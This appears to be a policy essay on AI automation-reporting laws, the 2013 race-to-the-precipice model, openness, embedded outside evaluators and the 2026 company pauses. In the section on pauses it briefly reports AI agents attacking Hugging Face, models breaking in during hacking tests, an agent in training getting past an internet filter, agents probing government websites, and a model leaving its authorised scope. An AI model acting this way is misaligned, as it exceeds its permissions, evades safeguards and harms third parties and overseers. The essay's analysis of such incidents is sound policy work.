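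Pistillo and colleagues want a US government body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to quickly write a minimum reporting standard focused on how far AI agents have taken over reviewing work and making decisions. This is a sensible priority, because AI already writes most of the code at the leading companies, and observers would learn little from a further rise in that share. A company that let AI approve its large training runs would have changed much more, even if its share of AI-written code stayed the same.

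The proposals differ on who should see the results. ARI would keep its disclosures confidential, while Fist and colleagues generally prefer publication and would reserve only particularly sensitive information for the government. Confidential reports may be fuller, but outside researchers could not check whether the government had understood them. Confidentiality would also remove the public pressure that might make officials act.

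Ziosi and colleagues, in the Carnegie Endowment report on California's law, define recursive self-improvement as AI fully automating AI research. If companies had to report only at that point, the reports would come late, because by the 1/*h* formula a company could already be working up to ten times as fast while people still did a tenth of the research. Faster progress also weakens Carnegie's argument for gathering evidence before regulating, because the evidence goes out of date sooner.

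No state yet requires companies to report automation figures. California would probably need a new statute to do so, but New York could use its rule-making power once the RAISE Act takes effect. New York's new office could ask companies for the share of research that AI leads, the pace of progress, and prompt notice of any sudden change in either.

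## Could more visibility make a race between developers more dangerous?

If a company had to publish how fast it was automating its own research, regulators could judge the danger better, but rivals could also judge how far ahead it was. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) argued in *Racing to the Precipice* that competitors who know each other's strength may take more risks. Their technical report, from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, uses a small mathematical model of teams racing to build the first AI.

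### Why a narrow lead is dangerous

In the model, each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how much it minds losing, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it minds a rival's success as much as a disaster. Each team chooses the safety level that serves it best, given what the others choose.

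Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower has two options:

- It can win by choosing a safety level just below *s* − *D*, which is worth almost *s* − *D* to it.
- It can let the leader win, which is worth *s* × (1 − *e*).

The follower does better by winning if *s* − *D* is greater than *s* × (1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*. The leader therefore has to keep its safety level at or below *D*/*e*, or the follower will overtake it. If *D*/*e* is 1 or more, the leader can choose total safety and stay ahead.

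With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can choose safety of at most 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 without giving the follower a reason to overtake it, so the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. If the leader chose 0.5, the follower could win with safety just under 0.3, which is worth more to it than the 0.25 it would get by losing. With the same lead and enmity of 1, the leader could choose at most 0.2, and the chance of disaster would be 80 per cent. With enmity of 0.2 or less, the leader could choose total safety.

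### What happens when teams know less

To compare this with races in which teams know less, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is large, ability mostly decides the race, and a team gains little by skimping on safety. With two teams, the safety levels they choose, up to a maximum of 1, are:

- µ/(2*e*) if neither team knows any capability, even its own
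- *c*/(1 + *e*) if each team knows only its own capability
- *D*/*e* for the leader if both capabilities are public

The table gives the overall chance of disaster from their formulas for two teams.

| Enmity (*e*) | Maximum capability (µ) | No capabilities known | Each team knows its own | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
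| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Ignorance is the safest condition in every row. If a team that knows nothing cuts its safety, it raises the risk of disaster in every race it would have won anyway, but changes the result only when the race is very close. In the second row, both teams choose total safety. If one of them cut its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning would rise by almost ten percentage points, which would add just under 0.05 to its expected payoff, but the extra risk of disaster would subtract nearly 0.06. A follower that can see it is 0.2 behind, however, knows how large a cut would win.

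Teams that know only their own capability take risks when they are weak, so the winner is careless only when every team is weak. When capabilities are public, the winner is careless whenever the two best teams are close, even if both are strong. Close races are more common than races where every team is weak when µ is large, which is why public information does worse in the third and fifth rows. Public information does better in the first two rows, so the claim in the paper's abstract that danger rises the more teams know is too broad. Armstrong and colleagues give the exception later and suggest encouraging teams to share information when both µ and enmity are low.

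Adding competitors usually raises the chance of disaster. With the values in the second row, going from two teams to five raises it from zero to 60 per cent if the teams have no information, and from 42 to 67 per cent if they have full information.

The safest case, in which developers don't know even their own capabilities, probably no longer applies. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues could say that AI researchers were effectively in that position, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. Developers now test their systems constantly and publish many of the scores. The 2013 model of the race also leaves out customers, employees and governments, and it allows for only one race with one winner.

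### Which kinds of openness sharpen a race

The race model treats information as a single thing that teams have or lack. Bostrom's 2017 paper, *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, distinguished between openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. He thought openness about safety techniques and goals was plausibly good, but that openness about code, science and possibly capabilities could tighten the competition around the time advanced AI arrives.

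Bostrom reasons that if everybody has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in their data and computing power, so more of them will be near the front. If a developer with a long lead finishes a powerful system but needs another six months to make it controllable, it can take the time. If many rivals are close behind, at least one is likely to go ahead without adequate safeguards, and the careful developer gives up its influence by waiting. The same happens if safeguards make a system slower, as in Bostrom's example of a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one.

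Openness may also speed up AI development in general, though Bostrom expected the effect to be modest. He thought safety research was likely to be fairly open anyway, so it would gain less from further openness than other AI research would, and could fall behind.

This is a serious objection to the open designs that Hibbard, Goertzel and Pitt wanted. Hibbard expected benign developers to out-compete malicious ones, but in Bostrom's scenario benign developers can also cause harm if they are unwilling to wait. Bostrom agreed with the early writers that openness makes it less likely that one small group will control advanced AI, but he doubted that having many AIs would keep any one of them in check, because developers who share code may also share its flaws.

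He still favoured partial openness that would let outsiders contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans and goals. This kind of openness is much closer to today's transparency laws than to open source.

### What the laws tell rivals

SB 53 requires developers to summarise the results of their risk tests when they release a model. By then rivals can try the model themselves, so the summaries add little to what they could soon find out about its abilities. The abilities of an unreleased model reveal more about who is ahead, but under SB 53 only officials can see reports on those.

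The race model therefore gives a reason for some of the confidentiality in these laws, since it favors keeping capability figures from competitors, though not from regulators. It also supports proposals to give officials exact figures on automated research while the public sees a rounded trend. Companies weaken this argument when they advertise their own capabilities, as Anthropic did by publishing the share of its research that Claude leads and OpenAI did by announcing the mathematical results of a model it had not released.

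Disclosing safety practices could also make a race more dangerous. In the model, a follower who learns that the leader is taking more care than *D*/*e* also learns that it can win with less care. Some companies' policies already make their precautions depend on what rivals do. If a published report showed that a competitor had released a comparable model without safeguards, for example, OpenAI could cite it as a reason to loosen its own.

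A company can also gain from being seen as careful, though. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how, when a recruit joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few recruits have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a race to the top. The only evidence he offers is his own experience, and he admits that being the leading company strengthens the effect but also speeds up the whole field.

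### What an agreement would need

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams might agree to take fewer risks than each would choose alone. They do not model such an agreement, but the earlier example, with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, shows how much it would help.

If each team chooses its safety level alone, the result is worth 0.4 to the leader and 0.2 to the follower. Both do better if they keep a promise of total safety, which gives the leader 1 and the follower 0.5. But the follower could secretly cut its safety to just under 0.8, win the race and get almost 0.8. The leader can predict this, so it has little reason to keep its promise.

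The follower's choice changes if the leader would notice the cut early enough to respond. Keeping the promise is worth 0.5 to the follower, while breaking it would return both teams to choosing alone, which is worth only 0.2 to the follower. Information about whether a rival is keeping its word can therefore make both teams safer, even though information about the rival's capability may make them less safe. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge part of this in a footnote, warning that secrecy can interfere with the trust that agreements need.

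On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask for a pause. According to Reece (2026), they argued that society "may need the option to buy time". Bostrom had feared that a close race would remove that option. Two days later, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported a growing consensus that a slowdown might soon be necessary but that no company could risk slowing down alone.

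In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) proposed that companies first give outside evaluators access like that of employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. He called the evaluators the key step for "verifiability". They would check whether a company follows the practices it claims to, and he compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. He warned that some kinds of coordination are legally difficult and need government support, presumably because competition law restricts what rivals may agree among themselves.

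*Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised the same day that his company would also admit independent evaluators with employee-like access. One company's public commitment had led its closest rival to match it within hours, the opposite of what the race model would predict. But admitting evaluators takes much less time than delaying a model, so the promise is fairly easy to match.

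### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the company cannot veto METR's findings. Anthropic can demand redactions in narrow categories, and METR may publicly dispute them without revealing the removed material.

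Evaluators still cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic withholds the architecture partly because evaluators may also work for its competitors, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that the company also considers details of its computing power and training too commercially sensitive to publish, and offers evaluators deep access instead.

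This arrangement suits the problem in the race model fairly well. If METR had similar teams at two companies, it could tell each whether the other was keeping to an agreed limit without passing on designs or test scores. Disclosure under SB 53 is a poor way to check this. Suppose both companies promised, in the frameworks the law requires, not to use a new model for research until 14 days after training it. A company that dropped the promise would have 30 days to publish the change, so its rival might not learn of it until more than two weeks after the wait should have ended.

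The evaluators' independence is less secure. The companies choose who examines them, and according to a Reuters report carried by CNA, both Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing part of an Anthropic risk report, still needs Anthropic's approval to publish. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi thinks the promise of employee-like access "has not entirely survived contact with reality", because the companies have intellectual property to protect.

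The voluntary White House accord of September would extend outside evaluation across the industry. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not establish a common auditor or testing method. If each company has a different evaluator using different tests, rivals will find it hard to tell whether they are all keeping to the same limit.

### Why the companies paused

The companies announced several pauses and delays between August and November 2026.

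| Announced or reported | Company | What it stopped or delayed | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on its latest models, with its largest planned run on hold until 28 August | Followed the attack on Hugging Face |
| 31 August | Anthropic | External hacking evaluations, and riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks | Followed its models' break-ins during hacking tests |
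| By 25 September | OpenAI | Other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | An agent in training had got past an internet filter |
| 28 September | OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Training of its next model, for at least six weeks | The company wanted to improve security and alignment |

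OpenAI's *Path to Astra* and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describe the August pauses. The Press Trust of India attributed OpenAI's September pause to the internet filter, while the Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents probed US government websites. Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report on the shelved release.

No public evidence shows that a legally required disclosure prompted any of these pauses. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents with the victim's help, not through a report to the state. The September decisions followed an incident in OpenAI's training and its internal tests. Anthropic said no safety or security incident had triggered its November delay, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article on Freedom Bunker, a site that republishes news. Confidential reports to officials may have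 played a part in one of these decisions, but the companies' stated reasons do not depend on them.

Disclosure that no law required had a more visible effect. One of Amodei's two reasons for wanting to slow down was the Hugging Face attack, and he linked to METR's investigation of it. The other was that AI was already speeding up AI research. He argued that every leading developer should act as if the attack had happened to it. His essay may also have had commercial motives, since Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some readers took it for marketing ahead of Anthropic's public offering. Even so, a rival's detailed account of a failure gave him a public argument for caution, and nothing in the account helped Anthropic build a stronger model.

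In November, Anthropic chose on its own to delay training its next model until January. It also promised not to use a newly trained frontier model for research on improving AI, except safety research, during the first 14 days. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks the 14-day wait is hopelessly short. He imagines that Claude might need only six more generations to reach a dangerous level. Six 14-day waits would add at most 84 days, compared with 360 to 540 days under the proposed law. They could add less, because older models can continue the research during each wait.

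Amodei described the six-week delay as "very substantial", because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Freedom Bunker notes that Google, which announced no delay, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Google had probably planned these releases well before Anthropic announced its delay, so they do not show that Google was exploiting Anthropic's caution. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of the announcement. Investors therefore did not seem to think the delay would ruin the company.

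### The United States and China

Countries would find it harder to reach an agreement than companies would. According to Alberto, President Trump rejected a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins". In the race model, that attitude puts enmity close to 1, where the leader can take only as many safety precautions as its lead allows. The Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt "to curb China's AI development".

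Amodei wants any slowdown to preserve America's lead and supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. The race model partly supports him, since a larger lead, *D*, lets the leader be more careful. But Armstrong and colleagues recommend reducing enmity by building trust and sharing technology, and export controls do the opposite. If a restriction widened the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but raised enmity from 0.5 to 0.9, the leader's safety level in the model would fall from 0.4 to 0.33.

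After Xi Jinping's state visit in September, the White House announced steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Each government could use the hotline to warn the other about a dangerous failure at home without revealing which country has the stronger models. But neither the hotline nor satellite images, which reveal a site's capacity but not its use, would show whether either country had slowed its training. A slowdown agreement would therefore need inspectors inside the laboratories of both countries.
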